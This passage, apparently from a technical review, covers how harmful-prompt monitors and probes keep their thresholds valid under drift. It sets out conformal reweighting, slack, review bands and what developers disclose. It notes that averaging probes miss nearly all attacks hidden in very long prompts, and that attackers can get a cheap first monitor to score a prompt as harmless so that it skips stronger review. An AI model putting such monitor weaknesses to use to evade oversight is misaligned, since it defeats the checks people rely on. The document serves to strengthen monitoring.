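After an alarm, Leong's system gave more weight to old examples that resembled the new prompts, then recalculated the conformal threshold. This was meant to restore 90% coverage without new labels. The table shows coverage at each stage for two of the shifts.

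| Classifier | Before the shift | Paraphrases | Paraphrases, adapted | Attack strings | Attack strings, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% |

Only DeBERTa recovered much, and only on paraphrases. The system calculates the weights by training a small model to tell old prompts from new ones using their internal states. Each state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, but there were only a few hundred prompts, so the small model could often separate the two groups perfectly. When it did, every old example looked equally unlike the new prompts and received the same minimum weight, so the system had almost no way to adapt, and its output would not have shown the deployer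 this.

First reducing each state to 32 numbers raised coverage on the published jailbreaks by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this remedy on the other shifts.

The test also went beyond what the method is designed to handle. All the old examples were benign and all the new ones were harmful, so there were no old harmful examples to give more weight to. The results show that reweighting cannot replace labelled examples of a new kind of harm. They are weaker evidence of how reweighting would perform if only the style of the prompts changed.

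### Slack below the permitted error rate

A threshold can stay valid despite some drift if its error rate starts well below the limit. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of this in *CARE*, using medical summaries written by a language model. Their system points clinicians to source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. They set it to miss at most 15% of true omissions on average, with 95% confidence.

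The thresholds missed an average of 2% to 10% of omissions on new documents from the dataset used to set each one. When the researchers applied each threshold unchanged to the other four datasets, 19 of 20 transfers stayed within the 15% limit. The exception was a threshold set on discharge summaries, which missed 15.5% of omissions in hospital-course notes, compared with 10.3% for the threshold set on those notes.

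A related control for invented statements started with an error rate closer to its limit on some datasets, averaging 12.7% against a limit of 15% for discharge summaries. When the researchers set its threshold on short documents and applied it to long ones, the error rate rose to 17.5%.

The slack made more work for clinicians. Thresholds certified in advance highlighted 1.08 to 2.51 times as much source text as the best thresholds chosen without a guarantee. On the three datasets with long documents, clinicians had to look at 62% to 72% of the source sentences. Bedi and colleagues warn that a transferred threshold is inefficient even when it stays within the limit, and recommend recalibrating for each new setting.

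Their limit applies to missed errors, so keeping the miss rate further below the limit than required produces extra flags. If a monitor limits false alarms instead, the same excess caution causes it to miss more harm.

| Method | Data needed | What it restores | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated-rate check | Stored benign prompts | Nothing, but it reveals changes in false positives | Only harmful scores have changed |
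| Threshold reset | Stored or fresh benign prompts | False-positive rate | The prompts no longer resemble traffic |
| Rank matching | Unlabelled traffic before and after | False-positive rate, if the mix is stable | The harmful share changes |
| Conformal threshold | Labelled cases like those in deployment | Nothing, but it limits one kind of error from the start | Deployment data differ |
| Reweighted conformal threshold | Labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones | Some coverage | Old and new cases separate too easily |
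| Slack | An estimate of likely drift | Nothing, but it keeps errors within the limit | Drift exceeds the slack |

### What developers disclose

Google has published how its researchers choose thresholds, but not the threshold of the probes it uses with Gemini. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted error on validation data. Flagging one more percentage point of ordinary prompts adds as much to this error as missing ten more percentage points of attacks. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions have a much lower weight.

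They also report error rates at the fixed threshold for each kind of test prompt, which reveals failures that a single average would hide. They trained these probes and chose their thresholds on short prompts, but the long prompts in the table contain around 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
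| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Best average over any ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

In the first probe, a harmful request has little effect on the average. The second uses the highest token score, and a long prompt has so many tokens that one usually scores high. The third combines a weighted average with a maximum, and its threshold worked reasonably well at both lengths. This design change solved a problem that resetting a single threshold could not, because the service receives long and short prompts at the same time.

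Anthropic discloses more about rates than about thresholds. It set its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection, then reported how much production traffic they flagged. Cunningham and colleagues' study of cheaper detectors gives no production threshold. Rates are more useful to outsiders than a threshold in unknown units. To work out how much drift a monitor could tolerate, outsiders would also need to know how many benign items score just below the threshold.

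### What to report, store and re-measure

Before release, a developer should report the false-positive and true-positive rates at the fixed threshold, measured on data not used to set it. Gao adds that the report should define what counts as one alarm (a message, a conversation or a task) and state how many independent benign cases support the threshold. Kramár and colleagues show that separate rates for different kinds of benign traffic would make the report more informative.

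The developer can express the margin as the smallest upward shift in the benign scores that would double the false-positive rate, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. For monitor A at a 1% target, this is about 0.27. Linearly compressing the scores does not change this figure, and a deployer can compare it directly with the drift seen in past updates.

The deployer should store the benign prompts, the system prompt and formatting used with them, and a smaller set of labelled harmful prompts for each category of concern. Both sets of prompts should be rerun whenever the underlying model, the monitor or the system prompt changes. A new language, product or type of user requires new benign prompts, because the old ones cannot represent that traffic.

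Between these tests, the deployer can use the share of traffic that the monitor flags as a rough check when harm is rare. The deployer should also count missing scores. Leong found that with a limit of 16 output tokens, three reasoning models used as monitors returned no valid scores in 100 attempts, because they reached the limit before answering. Software that replaced each missing answer with a default score would have hidden the failure.

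### Using a review band

A small drift changes the monitor's decision only for items near the threshold. A deployer can use two thresholds to send these items to a slower check. The monitor passes items below the lower threshold, raises an alarm for items above the upper one, and sends the rest for review. Kramár and colleagues used this arrangement with a probe as the monitor and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the slower check. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini gave a lower error than either system alone, although the uncertainty was large.

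They chose the band to balance cost against error, but a deployer could also match its width to the expected drift. Suppose monitor A has a threshold of 0.316 and its scores may drift by 0.02 in either direction. A band from 0.296 to 0.336 sends 2.4% of benign items for review. If all scores rise by 0.02, only 1% of benign items raise an immediate alarm, and the share sent for review rises to 5.4%. If all scores fall by 0.02, 95.3% of harmful items still reach either review or an alarm, the same share that the single threshold caught before the drift. A sudden change in the share of items sent for review is also an early sign of drift.

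The band is less useful against deliberate attacks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets the first monitor to score a prompt as clearly harmless will keep it from reaching the stronger monitor.

### When a wider margin helps more than resetting

A wider relative margin lets a deployer leave slack for drift without losing many detections. To leave slack, the deployer raises the threshold so that the false-positive rate stays within a limit of 1% even after benign scores rise by the amount stated in the table. The table shows the share of harmful items that three monitors catch, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread for benign and harmful items.

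| Separation between groups | No slack | Slack for a rise of 0.4 standard deviations | Slack for a rise of 1.3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 37% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 standard deviations | 95% | 90% | 65% |
| 6 standard deviations | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99% |

Absorbing the worst update in Shire and Kim's study would require raising the threshold by roughly 1.3 standard deviations. Their probes on Aegis 2.0 had a separation of only about 2, so that much slack would have made them almost useless. Resetting the threshold kept detection at 35%. A deployer with a weak probe should therefore reset the threshold after every update, which is practical because the deployer usually knows when an update will happen.

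Margin matters more when drift arrives without warning or affects only some of the traffic. Resetting the threshold comes too late for prompts the monitor has already scored, and one threshold cannot suit several kinds of prompt whose scores have moved in different directions. Margin also matters more when drift is small, because resets are imprecise. If a deployer resets the threshold on a fresh sample of 1,000 benign prompts, sampling error can raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.7%, the same effect as a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in the benign scores. Frequent resets on samples of that size cannot reliably correct smaller drifts.

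The slack works as planned only if the separation holds on unfamiliar prompts. Sim and Park's linear probe lost most of its separation on the hardest new benchmarks, so a deployer who used the training figure to estimate how much harm the monitor would miss because of the slack would greatly underestimate it.
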